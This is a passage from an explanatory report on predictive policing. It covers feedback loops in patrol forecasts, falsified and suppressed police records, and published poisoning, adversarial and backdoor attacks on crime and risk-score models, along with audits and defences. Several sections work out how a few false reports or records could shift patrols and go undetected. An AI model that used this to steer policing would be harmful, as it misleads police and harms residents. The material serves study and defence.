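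The Post's reporters also obtained detailed records from 23 police departments. Fifteen had arrested people suggested by the software, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. This figure is a better measure of how well the human check works than the number of wrongful arrests, because it includes cases in which the software happened to be right.

### When police follow the procedure

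Police can reasonably argue that a face match should start an investigation, which will expose most errors. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) says that the investigating officer considers all the available evidence and follows up every reasonable line of enquiry. It cites a South Wales study in which identifications took around fourteen days without the software and typically minutes with it. South Wales Police arrested Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus, after searching with CCTV images, including some from the bus. A court jailed him for life in 2021.

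Walters's case shows that a fast lead can be valuable, and a conviction means that other evidence had to stand up in court. But because the candidate was right, the case doesn't show how well reviewers reject wrong ones. An investigator who gets a name in minutes has nearly fourteen extra days to check it, but may feel that the work is already done.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance, such as a fingerprint, a bank record or the location of a phone, helps most. For example, the phone data that cleared Williams in July showed where he was in February, so it could have cleared him before his arrest in April.

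## How can a few false records change where police are sent?

A few false records can draw patrols to a place where officers find real crime, which seems to confirm the false records. Police patrol where the software forecasts the most crime, record the offences they find there, and feed those records into the next forecast. Because the police help create the evidence for a forecast, it is harder to check than a doubtful face match, which a detective can compare with other evidence, such as phone data.

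### The loop as an urn of coloured balls

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this loop as an urn of red and black balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball represents one in area B. The colour of a ball drawn at random each day decides which area the only officer patrols, so each area's chance of a patrol is proportional to its recorded crimes. The ball then goes back, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

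Suppose the officer is equally likely to discover a crime on a visit to either area. If A has a records and B has b, A's share of the patrols is p = a / (a + b). The next record comes from A with probability p, because that is how often the officer is there. A's expected share after that record is

p · (a + 1) / (a + b + 1) + (1 − p) · a / (a + b + 1) = (a + p) / (a + b + 1) = p

An area's expected share of patrols stays at its starting value, but in any single run the actual share drifts and then settles. Ensign and colleagues show that it settles at a random value between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the two starting counts and not on the true crime rate. Two areas with equal crime can therefore end up with 60% and 40% of the patrols permanently. The records will seem to justify this split, because the area with 60% of the patrols also produces 60% of the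 discoveries. Assigning patrols by a fair coin toss each day would eventually produce records showing that the areas have equal crime.

### Five false records

Suppose A and B have equal crime and start with 10 records each, and someone adds five false records to A. The table shows how this and some other changes affect A's expected long-run share of patrols.

| Starting records in A and B | Change to A | A's expected share |
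|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | None | 50% |
| 10 and 10 | Five false records added | 60% |
| 10 and 10 | Five real records deleted | 33% |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | Five false records added | 50.1% |

With the five false records, A's chance of ending up with more than half of the patrols also rises from 50% to about 85%. Nothing in the model corrects this, because officers in A keep finding crime at the normal rate per visit. The tampering would be hard to spot from the result, since even without false records, A would end up with more than 60% of the patrols about one time in five by chance.

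This example assumes that there are only two areas, patrols are the only source of new records, records never expire, police presence doesn't deter crime, and the false records arrive early. With 1,000 records in each area, an attacker would need 500 false ones to reach 60%. A whole city's burglary records are therefore hard to skew, but forecasting software often ranks boxes the size of a city block, and many of those have only a few records.

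In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), PredPol co-founder Brantingham tested how false and missing records affect the self-exciting model described earlier. He simulated 620 crimes, randomly added or removed records equal to 2% to 20% of that total, and estimated the model's parameters again. Adding fewer than about 31 records (5%) changed the estimates no more than ordinary variation in crime did. Removing records had even less effect, mostly staying within that variation up to 20%.

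These limits are less reassuring about an attack than about scattered errors. Brantingham notes that the results might be quite different if the changes affected clusters of crimes, as an attacker's probably would. A false record also affects the forecast directly, without changing the model's parameters. In his simulation, the background rate was 0.5 crimes a day, and each crime set off an average of 0.6 more, nearly all within a day. With those values, one false record would more than double the next day's forecast for a place with no other recent crime. The effect would fade within days, but that may be long enough to draw police away from another place on a particular night.

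The effect of false records also depends on their location. If police patrol the twenty highest-ranked boxes, a few false records can move the twenty-first box onto the patrol list, but they have no effect on a box that police already patrol every day.

### When one area has more crime

The model behaves differently if the true crime rates differ even slightly. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, a patrol discovers crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, and B eventually gets all the patrols. If patrols start out equal, B supplies 52.4% of the new records, which raises its share of patrols, which in turn raises its share of new records. A fair allocation by crime would have kept B's share of patrols at 52.4%.

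However, the long run can be decades away. If both areas start with 10 records, B's file has to grow to about 865 before B gets 60% of the patrols, which takes more than 35 years on average with one patrol a day. Adding five false records to B's file would give B the same share immediately. If the attacker added them to A's file instead, the real difference in crime would eventually undo the damage, but this would take even longer.

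The loop runs faster if the software discards old records, because recent discoveries then count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, removing each record with a probability of 1% after every round. Based on crime alone, the area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the second-highest area, and 61.0% when paired with a random one. Over 1,000 simulated days, both simulations moved towards sending every patrol to the area with the most recorded incidents.

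### What reports from the public change

People also report crimes in places where no officer is patrolling. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the urn, assuming that they match the true crime rate in each area. The area with less crime then ends up with a share of patrols x equal to

x = (1 + κ) / 2 − √( ((1 + κ) / 2)² − κs )

Here s is that area's share of the crime, and κ measures how strongly public reports outweigh the loop. κ is the weighted rate of reports from both areas combined, divided by the weighted difference between the rates at which patrols discover crime in each area.

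If the crime rates are 10% and 20% and the model gives discovered and reported crimes equal weight, then s is one third and κ is 3. The lower-crime area gets 27% of the patrols instead of the 33% it should have, which is a moderate error but much better than losing every patrol.

In practice, the public may have an even larger influence. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make around 80% of crime reports and police on the scene make about 6%. If only 6% of the records in this example came from patrols, the quieter area would get 32.5% of the patrols, less than one percentage point below its fair share.

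Public reports also gradually reduce the effect of a single act of tampering. If the areas are equal and both kinds of record have equal weight, the expected share of 60% in the earlier example falls to about 52.5% by the time the two files hold 200 records. But someone who keeps adding false reports, one for every two real reports in A, can keep A's share at 60% indefinitely.

### Drug records in Oakland

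*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) contains the best-known simulation of the loop. Police records cannot show where crime really happened, so Lum and Isaac chose drug offences and estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland by combining a synthetic population of the city with a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These two areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. Most of their residents were non-white and had low incomes.

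Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have exposed Black people to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. It reproduced the pattern in the old records without any feedback.

To test for feedback, the researchers increased the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and included the extra crimes in the next forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted and untargeted places grew over the year. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what happens if extra patrols find extra crime, but not how much they would find. The estimates of drug use are also based on where people live, although some people buy or use drugs elsewhere.

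### Crimes that victims don't report

Software that uses only victims' reports can still send patrols to the wrong places. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) describes a simulation based on a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. The share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. The researchers simulated six years of crime, kept only the share that victims in each district would report, and trained a self-exciting model on those reported crimes. The model picked 50 one-square-kilometre hot spots each day.

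Usaquén had the highest share of crime victims, 18%, but the lowest reporting rate, 13%. The model gave it only about 20% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, got 126%. In the Rafael Uribe Uribe district, a square needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model marked it as a hot spot. A simple moving average produced similar errors, so the errors came mainly from the data.

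Akpinar and colleagues did not simulate patrols, so these errors arise without any feedback loop. Their results also show that an attacker doesn't have to invent records. Police in some places have discouraged victims from filing complaints, and each report they prevent lowers the forecast as much as deleting a record would.

One remedy is to divide each district's forecast by its reporting rate. In the simulation, this gave many districts roughly the right number of hot spots but often put them in the wrong squares, because a district-wide rate doesn't show which streets the missing crimes came from. It would also give false reports more weight where few people report crimes. In Usaquén, where the reporting rate is 13%, a false report would count as nearly eight crimes (1 / 0.13), compared with fewer than four in Kennedy.

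Poor or minority areas do not always report a smaller share of crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which 44% of assaults on Black victims by Black offenders were reported to the police, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. Each city would need its own survey. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026), published in November, offers a cheaper check that compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. It can flag an unusual area but does not estimate how much crime goes unreported there.

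### The vendors' reply

PredPol's tool left out arrests, and the company has said that it also used no drug offences or traffic citations. The firm behind HunchLab has said that its crime data comes from victims' reports. These claims are a strong objection to applying the Oakland results to their products, because police mostly find drug offences themselves, whereas burglary victims usually call them. If patrols add no records, the feedback loop in the urn model disappears.

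In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest, and that reports from the public are uneven too. Evidence from Bogotá supports her second point, but uneven reporting produces a lasting error rather than a self-reinforcing one. The vendors' choice of data weakens the feedback loop considerably but does not stop false reports from the public.

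*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides the main field evidence. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps with 20 boxes to patrol. Software picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a police analyst picked them on the others, but the officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and were based on reported crimes.

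| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in software's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analysts | Arrests per reported crime, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The software's boxes had roughly twice as many arrests as the analysts' boxes, and roughly two or more times as many reported crimes. Their arrests per crime were about the same as in the analysts' boxes in two divisions and lower in Foothill. The racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when the software chose the boxes and days when the analysts did.

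The trial therefore gives no sign that the software made arrests more biased than the analysts' choices did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show either was fair. It also doesn't test the feedback loop, because the software and the analysts took turns in the same divisions for six to eight months, and the study didn't track how the forecasts changed over time. The researchers add that pessimism may be warranted if a police force based its forecasts on arrests or on offences that officers have discretion to pursue.

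Patrols may also prevent crime, which would weaken the feedback loop. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, while 20,000 patrols led to four arrests. According to *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), the trial focused on offences whose reporting depends relatively little on whether police are present. Under such conditions, patrols sent because of a false record would add almost no new records, so the false hot spot would fade as the original record aged.

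There is little evidence from ordinary use. Gizmodo and The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million real PredPol predictions for 38 American police forces and sheriffs' offices and found more predictions in areas with more Black, Latino and poor residents. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction for that day. The predictions may have had little effect on arrests, or officers may have ignored them. It is unclear which, because almost no department would say how it had acted on them.

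### Newer simulations

Researchers have since moved from urn models to simulations of whole cities. *FairSense* (2025), a simulation tool for detecting unfairness that develops over time, includes predictive policing as a test case. It describes how a short rise in crime or a single inaccurate prediction could start the feedback loop. A false record can make crime appear to rise or cause an inaccurate prediction.

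*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot spot maps across 300 simulated days in Baltimore. The simulations used real crime records and eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether the public reported any of it. Averaged over the whole period, PredPol was the most accurate in seven settings and had the smallest gap in police numbers between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. But by the last day, a hot spot map based on a year of data was the most accurate in six.

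Patrols became more concentrated under every method, so a police force cannot avoid the feedback loop by going back to simple maps. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster, although a map based on a single month changed fastest by one of their measures. In some settings, the bias was towards more police in White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

The simulation probably exaggerates the loop. It gives one officer in a neighbourhood a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, and two officers a 75% chance, which is hard to reconcile with four arrests in 20,000 patrols. It also replays a fixed list of crimes, so patrols cannot prevent any. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) uses a more realistic model in which police presence deters burglars, arrests remove some of them, and patrols follow delayed data.

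### Discounting crimes that patrols were likely to find

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that works on the data and leaves the forecasting software unchanged. When an officer discovers a crime, the police keep the record only with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If A gets a share p of the patrols, and λ_A and λ_B are the chances of discovering a crime on a visit to each area, the chances of adding a record on a given day are

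A: p · λ_A · (1 − p)

B: (1 − p) · λ_B · p

The factor p(1 − p) appears in both, so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, however the patrols were divided. In the tampering example, A's expected share would fall from 60% to about 51% after 200 more records. If A got 90% of the patrols and crime were equal in the two areas, the correction would discard 82% of the police's discoveries. The police could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas.

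Ensign and colleagues also tested the filter on PredPol's algorithm, again with the Oakland data, in 300 one-year simulations. Patrol shares varied widely between simulations without the filter. Adding it made them fluctuate around the correct values, but the forecasts were still noisy.

The correction assumes that the crimes officers find depend on patrols in the same simple way as in the urn model. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that the real relationship between crime, policing and arrests is often unknown and very hard to infer from data. If patrols deter crime, for example, officers already find fewer crimes in a heavily patrolled area, and discounting those crimes makes the area look safer than it would be without the police. The filter also does not adjust public reports, so it cannot correct uneven reporting.

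The discount was also not designed to stop an attacker. It doesn't apply to false records entered as calls from the public. A false report of a crime discovered by an officer would have more effect in a lightly patrolled area than in a heavily patrolled one. If area A gets 10% of the patrols and area B gets 90%, the police would keep a false discovery in A 90% of the time and one in B only 10%.

A sound correction achieves nothing if commanders don't follow it. In a preliminary draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) tested 182 Colombian police captains, who often assign patrols. The captains saw the number of reported crimes in two fictitious neighbourhoods and the share of crimes that people report in each, then guessed which had more crime. For instance, 120 reports at a reporting rate of 75% mean 160 crimes, while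 100 reports at 50% mean 200, so the neighbourhood with fewer reports has more crime.

The captains were right 77% of the time when the raw counts gave the correct answer, but only 41% of the time when they had to adjust for reporting rates. In a version where each guess affected later reporting rates and one group of neighbourhoods started with higher rates, 37% of captains kept predicting too much crime in that group. Advice from an algorithm that made the adjustment did not improve the average result. Captains who already adjusted for reporting rates followed the advice, while those who did not adjust overrode it.

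## Has the data behind crime predictions been manipulated, and would anyone notice?

Police in several American cities have falsified, downgraded or suppressed crime records, and forecasting software has had access to data from some of the same departments. No one is known to have manipulated records to steer a forecast. The usual motive is to make crime look lower or officers look busier, and any change in the forecast is a side effect.

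### Pressure for lower crime figures

Commanders whose careers depend on crime statistics have a reason to change them. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) cites a survey of more than a hundred retired New York police captains and higher-ranking officers, who said that intense pressure to show less crime every year had led some supervisors to manipulate the figures. Some precinct commanders went to crime scenes and talked victims out of filing complaints. An independent audit commissioned by the department later confirmed that officers had downgraded crimes.

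Downgrading a crime means recording it as something less serious, so software that forecasts only serious crime never counts it. Suppose one street has ten serious assaults and the local police downgrade three of them, while another street has eight, all recorded honestly. The forecast will rank the second street higher.

New York officers also planted drugs on innocent people and falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses. The figures for serious crime were therefore too low, and those for street arrests were too high. A forecast based on reported felonies could underestimate crime, while one based on arrests could overestimate it.

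The Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, which hid a 7% rise in violent crime. The error came to light only in 2015, when the force was already working with PredPol. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that the wrong records reached PredPol's software.

In the most recent case, the inspector general of Washington, D.C., reviewed the city's crime data from 2015 to 2025 after the federal government accused its police of manipulating their figures. *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (Fields, 2026) reports that the review did not point to fraud or intent, but found that the checks on crime reports had broken down. After the department dissolved its independent review unit in 2013, misclassified crimes and incomplete explanations could be approved without correction. Misclassified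 crimes make a forecast less accurate whether or not the errors are deliberate.

### Invented stops and gang members

Officers can also add people and events that should not be in the files. The US Department of Justice found that New Orleans officers had wrongly targeted and arrested transgender residents, sometimes fabricating evidence. In Chicago, it found video and other evidence that contradicted officers' reports, some of which had led to false arrests and convictions.

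In 2020, California's attorney general barred police from using the Los Angeles Police Department's entries in CalGang, the state's shared gang database, after allegations that officers had falsified records of people they stopped. Until April 2019, the department had also run LASER, a programme that gave people five points for gang membership and one for each recorded street contact. A false record made before then could have raised someone's score, but it is not publicly known whether any did.

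In 2023, analysts at the University of Connecticut compared the state police's records of traffic tickets with those of the courts. About 26,000 police records of tickets from 2014 to 2021 had no match in the court records and were probably false. A later outside investigation attributed most of the mismatches to error rather than intent. The false records had gone into a database for monitoring racial profiling, where they could make the police look fairer or less fair than they were. They are not known to have been used in crime predictions. The analysts could find them only because the courts kept separate records.

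### Callers, hackers and burglars

Members of the public make false reports too. Richardson and colleagues mention a caller in Wisconsin who reported suspected drug activity by a Black politician who was canvassing for votes. They also cite a study that found complaints to New York's non-emergency line rose most in poorer, mainly non-white neighbourhoods with the largest influx of white residents. Most such callers probably believe what they say or dislike what they see. Someone who wanted to divert patrols could make false reports on the same line, but no such case seems to have come to light.

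Evidence of manipulation by outsiders is weaker still, with no documented case of an outsider altering the records behind a forecast. Vice reported in 2018 that PredPol's website exposed the login pages of 17 American police departments, though an attacker would still have needed a password. In the "BlueLeaks" breach of 2020, hackers copied a very large collection of American police files. Hackers can therefore certainly reach police data, but copying files does not change the originals.

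Offenders who adapt to patrols change where, when or how they commit crimes without falsifying any data, and the forecast is out of date until it reflects the change. The self-exciting model described earlier uses patterns of repeat crimes, such as a burglar returning to the same street. A burglar who moves on each time contributes little to that pattern.

Criminologists call the movement of crime away from patrols "displacement". Youngsub Lee of University College London described a review of 161 studies of place-based prediction to the National Academies workshop. Only three of the studies combined a randomised field trial with a check for displacement. Research on ordinary hot spot patrols is more reassuring. Weisburd and colleagues published an experiment in Jersey City in 2006 in which crime also tended to fall near the patrolled areas. That experiment tested police crackdowns on drugs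 and prostitution, so it is weak evidence about burglars who have learned how forecasting software works.

### Thirteen police forces under investigation

Richardson and colleagues chose 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used forecasting systems around the time of an official investigation, court order or settlement over corrupt, biased or otherwise illegal policing. They compared the findings against each police force with public documents about its software.

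In nine places, data from the period of misconduct was available to a forecasting system. The study's appendix lists the other four (Baltimore, Ferguson, Milwaukee and Maricopa County in Arizona) as unclear, although its introduction includes Maricopa among the nine. The table follows the appendix.

| Place | Misconduct found | Forecasting | Known connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Biased use of force and poor data collection, 2011–2016 | Strategic Subjects List; risk terrain software | Both used arrests and other police data |
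| New Orleans | Unlawful stops, searches and arrests, 2005–2011 | Palantir, 2012–2018 | Used the department's data |
| New York | Unconstitutional stops and searches, 2003–2012 | HunchLab pilot, 2015 | Used past crime data |
| Philadelphia | Unconstitutional stops, 2005–2010 and 2017 | Pilot in 2010; HunchLab from 2013 | Pilot used police data |
| Newark | Unlawful stops, and theft by officers, 2007–2012 | Risk terrain pilot, 2012; PredPol | PredPol used past crime data |
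| Seattle | Excessive force, 2009–2011 | PredPol from 2013 | Used crime data back to 2008 |
| Miami | Excessive force with firearms, 2008–2011 | IBM, 2011; HunchLab, 2014–2017 | IBM's system used past crime data |
| Boston | Discriminatory stops, 2007–2010 | Review of past patrols; plans for a system | Review used data from 2000–2009 |
| Suffolk County | Bias against Latinos, 2004–2011 | Unknown product, since 2012 | Media reports of its use |

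These connections vary greatly in strength. Showing that misconduct corrupted a forecast requires evidence that particular records were wrong, that the software used them, and that they changed its output. The study mostly shows that the software could have used records from a department that was breaking the law. Excessive force by an officer in Miami or Seattle did not in itself create a false burglary report. Unlawful stops do produce tainted stop and arrest records, but the makers of PredPol and HunchLab have said that their software does not use arrest records.

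Richardson and colleagues reply that a vendor can't neatly separate clean records from dirty ones. Officers use discretion in deciding whether an incident is a crime and how to classify it, and a department that falsifies one kind of record may be careless with others. The New York and Los Angeles cases support this, because police there had downgraded reports of serious crime, which vendors treat as safer data. The argument justifies checking every category of record in such a department, but it doesn't show how much of the data is wrong.

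The 13 places also can't show how common the problem is. The researchers chose them because they had both misconduct and forecasting, and left out departments that nobody had investigated.

### From Chicago to Maricopa County

Chicago's Strategic Subjects List is the best-documented case of police records feeding into predictions. The early version ranked a few hundred people, but by 2017 the published data covered 398,684. The score used earlier arrests for violence, drugs and unlawful use of a weapon, gang affiliation, age at the latest arrest, and the number of times the person had been a victim of a shooting or assault. It counted arrests rather than convictions, so a wrongful arrest could raise someone's score even if a court later cleared them.

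An analysis by Upturn and The New York Times found that more than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been a victim of crime. Almost 70% of that group, roughly 90,000 people, still had a high risk score. And 56% of the city's Black men under 30 had a score of some kind. The department's records are therefore directly linked to the list, but Richardson and colleagues do not trace any false arrest to a particular score.

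In New Orleans, the link is partly inferred. Presentations by city officials show that Palantir's system used calls for service, police reports and the cards officers fill in after stopping people. The researchers found no sign that anyone had cleaned the data after the Justice Department's criticism. They add that the system mostly identified young Black men as victims and perpetrators of violence, the same group that police had unlawfully targeted.

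That overlap is weak evidence by itself, as Richardson and colleagues partly acknowledge by mentioning other possible explanations. An accurate system would show the same pattern if young Black men were the most frequent victims. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe said at the National Academies workshop that more than 90% of shooting victims in Philadelphia were non-white. Records of shooting victims are much harder to fabricate than reports of suspicious people on the street.

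A federal court found that the Maricopa County sheriff's office had made unconstitutional and racially biased traffic stops. The office is not known to have had forecasting software, but it shared data with the city of Mesa, which bought PredPol in 2016. Whether Mesa gave the company any of the sheriff's records is unconfirmed. If it did, errors in those records could have affected Mesa's crime predictions without any misconduct by Mesa's own police.

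None of the legal agreements that Richardson and colleagues reviewed restricted the later use of data from the years of misconduct. They also found no evidence that vendors independently checked the records police gave them. A department could therefore reform its officers and still use the old data to predict crime.

### Attacks on models of events

Very little published research attacks a crime-forecasting algorithm directly. The closest work is *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Temporal Point Process*, a 2022 conference paper by Khorshidi, Wang and Mohler, the last of whom also helped develop PredPol's method. They write that "one can easily report a fake crime to mislead" a forecasting algorithm of this type.

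The researchers tried eight attacks on two neural networks that predict when the next event will happen. Five shift every event in the file slightly, which would require write access to the whole file. The simplest attack deletes the oldest event and adds one at a random time. It requires no knowledge of the model, and a member of the public could add the event with a phone call.

All of these attacks used simulated events, each of which set off an average of 0.8 further events directly. If θ is that average, one event leads to a total, including itself, of

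1 + θ + θ² + θ³ + … = 1 / (1 − θ)

For a θ of 0.8 the total is 5, and for 0.9 it is 10. Once θ reaches 1, the sum has no limit. Khorshidi's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Mechanisms to Improve Robustness*, reports that the attacks moved the simulated process past this point. A model fitted to such records would describe crimes that trigger more crimes without end. The neural networks kept their forecasts within the normal range, but according to the conference paper, a simpler model with a fixed formula would fail on the altered data. PredPol originally used a model of this simpler kind.

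In *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on real data, though not crime data. The attack reorders past events and then adjusts their times, while keeping the altered history close to the original. The table shows how often a model correctly predicted the type of the next event.

| Data | No attack | Attacker has a similar model | Attacker has the model itself |
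|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 43.7% | 16.0% | 9.2% |
| Twitter | 60.5% | 56.6% | 55.8% |
| Electricity use | 93.0% | 91.9% | 88.0% |
| Health | 63.7% | 61.7% | 42.6% |

The damage was severe for the shopping data and slight for most of the other datasets. The "similar model" had the same design and training data as the target, which an outsider could rarely arrange. On the shopping data, three of the four older attack methods that the team tried reduced the error in the predicted times instead of increasing it. The attacker also rewrites a whole history, which is realistic for an insider with access to the crime database but not for someone phoning in reports.

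In an experiment on roads around San Francisco Bay, *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022) found that false readings at some points also reduced the accuracy of forecasts at neighbouring points, by up to 47%. The forecasting model passes information along the road network, so errors spread too. Crime models that spread the effect of each crime over its surroundings might behave similarly, though the amount of error would depend on the model.

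An attacker could also leave a backdoor in a forecasting model. *BACKTIME* (2024) describes an attacker who inserts a short trigger pattern at chosen points in the training history and replaces the data that follows with a target pattern. The model should then forecast the target pattern whenever the trigger appears in recent data. In crime data, the trigger might be an unusual series of reports. The attacker would need to be able to edit the historical data, and someone with that access could change the forecast more simply by adding false crime records where they want patrols.

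### Poisoned risk scores

Researchers have made more direct attacks on models that score individual people. In 2020, Solans and colleagues added examples to the training data of several classifiers, designed to widen the differences in how they treated demographic groups. One of the datasets came from COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The attack worked whether the researchers knew the model or designed the examples using a substitute.

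In 2021, Mehrabi and colleagues also used COMPAS data, among other datasets, to test attacks that made a model's results less fair. One attack adds false examples that closely resemble chosen real people, so that the model learns the wrong answer for anyone similar. Another strengthens the statistical link between a person's group and the model's decision.

These experiments used fairly small datasets, and the attacker could invent complete examples, including the answer the model was supposed to learn. To do the same to a police list, an attacker would have to add false personal histories with false outcomes, such as a later arrest. An officer could create a few of those, but a member of the public would find it very hard.

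### When the forecast and the test share the same records

The usual test of a forecast is to count how many predicted crimes later appear in police records. If c is the true number of crimes in a place, r the share that police record correctly and f the number of false records, the file contains

R = r · c + f

The test sees only R. In the following invented example, three places look identical.

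| Place | True burglaries a month | Share recorded | False records | Burglaries on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80% | 0 | 8 |
| B | 16 | 50% | 0 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 80% | 4 | 8 |

A forecast of eight burglaries for each place would score perfectly, although B has more than three times as many as C. If false records continue at a steady rate, the software learns to predict them, and its forecasts match the next month's records. Honest recording would then make the forecasts look less accurate. If a station downgraded the same share of assaults every year, as may have happened in Los Angeles, an accuracy test would not reveal it.

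A sudden burst of false reports should cause a forecasting error, but the error could easily pass unnoticed. Suppose a grid cell averages two burglaries a month and someone adds three false ones, bringing a typical month's total to five. If burglaries were independent, a cell like this would reach five or more by chance in about 5% of months. In a city with 1,000 such cells, about 50 would reach five or more in an average month without any false reports. Real burglaries cluster, which would raise that number.

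A drop in accuracy doesn't prove tampering. When Khorshidi and colleagues trained their models on Chicago crime from 2016 to 2018 and tested them on 2020, the pandemic alone disrupted the forecasts. A steady average doesn't rule tampering out either. In *Alleviating Performance Disparity in Adversarial Spatiotemporal Graph Learning Under Zero-Inflated Distribution* (2025), an attack on a forecaster of Chicago road accidents lowered its detection rate for the rare class of outcomes from 19.3% to 16.2%, while the rate for the common class barely changed, from 94.1% to 93.9%. Most grid cells have no crime on most days, so an average over all of them could hide the same kind of damage to a crime forecast.

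Most published evaluations have the same limitation. Of the 161 studies in Lee's review, 155 tested an algorithm on past data without trying it in the field. Simulations have this limitation too. Semsar and colleagues assumed that Baltimore's database included every crime that had happened, which they acknowledge is untrue.

### Audits of forecasts in use

The Markup published the best-known accuracy audit in 2023. It examined 23,631 predictions that PredPol made in 2018 for places in Plainfield, New Jersey, that police did not patrol at the time. The audit sensibly left out patrolled places, since officers there might have prevented the crime. Fewer than 100 of the predictions, or less than half a percent, matched a later report of the predicted type of crime.

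The success rate is low partly because each prediction covered a small area and a single shift, when any particular crime is unlikely. If a random guess would have been right 0.1% of the time, a success rate of 0.4% would be four times as good as chance and still send officers to the wrong place 249 times out of 250. The audit shows that the predictions were of little practical use to Plainfield, but judging the algorithm would require comparing them with random or simple hot spot predictions. The audit also can't detect false records, because a false report in a predicted area would have counted as a success and an unreported burglary there as a failure.

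Lists of people are harder still to evaluate, because being on the list can change what police record. The RAND Corporation studied an early version of Chicago's list and found that it did not reduce gun violence or make the people on it less likely to become victims. People on the list were more likely than similar people to be arrested, and 50% more likely to have a contact card, the form officers complete after a street stop. The researchers suggested that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for shootings. If so, the list helped cause arrests that would then seem to confirm its scores.

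### The case for forecasting

Field trials give forecasting some support. In a randomised trial in Philadelphia, property crime was 31% lower in areas where crime was predicted and a marked police car patrolled, although violent crime did not change. Ratcliffe, one of the researchers, said the reduction amounted to three crimes over three months in three patrolled areas. The forecasts used victims' reports of crime rather than arrests.

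The six strongest studies in Lee's review found effects ranging from none to moderate. Lee concluded that forecasting can reduce crime but that the evidence is not yet strong enough to outweigh the concerns. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, is more optimistic. It treats careful, transparent forecasting as an extension of hot spot policing, which has much stronger evidence. That seems fair for the patrols, but evidence that patrols work in real hot spots doesn't show that a forecast has correctly identified one.

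Ratcliffe also argues that predictive software should be compared with what police do already. Before the software, a sergeant sent extra officers wherever he thought crime was likely, with his own biases and without explaining why. False records would mislead the sergeant too. The software at least produces a written prediction that someone can check later, as The Markup did in Plainfield.

The most useful study for detecting bad records used hospital data as well as police data. Florence and colleagues evaluated a scheme in Cardiff that combined the two to decide where to send officers. Hospital admissions for violence fell from 7 to 5 per 100,000 people in Cardiff and rose from 5 to 8 in comparison cities. But woundings recorded by the police rose from 54 to 82 in Cardiff and from 54 to 114 in the comparison cities. Anyone who had looked only at Cardiff's police records would have concluded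 that violence was getting worse.

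## Which defences work, and what does the law require to be tested?

Defences for face recognition need an outside check, as Cardiff's police records did, because developers usually build and test them against particular attacks. Most rules on police use of the software require tests of accuracy or bias, but few require anyone to attack the system and report the results.

### Checking that a face is real

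A passive spoof check examines ordinary pictures for signs of a print, screen or mask, such as printing dots or texture that doesn't match skin. An active check requires the person to turn their head, or changes the light and measures how the face reflects it. Some products add a depth sensor or an infrared camera, which makes a flat photograph easier to detect.

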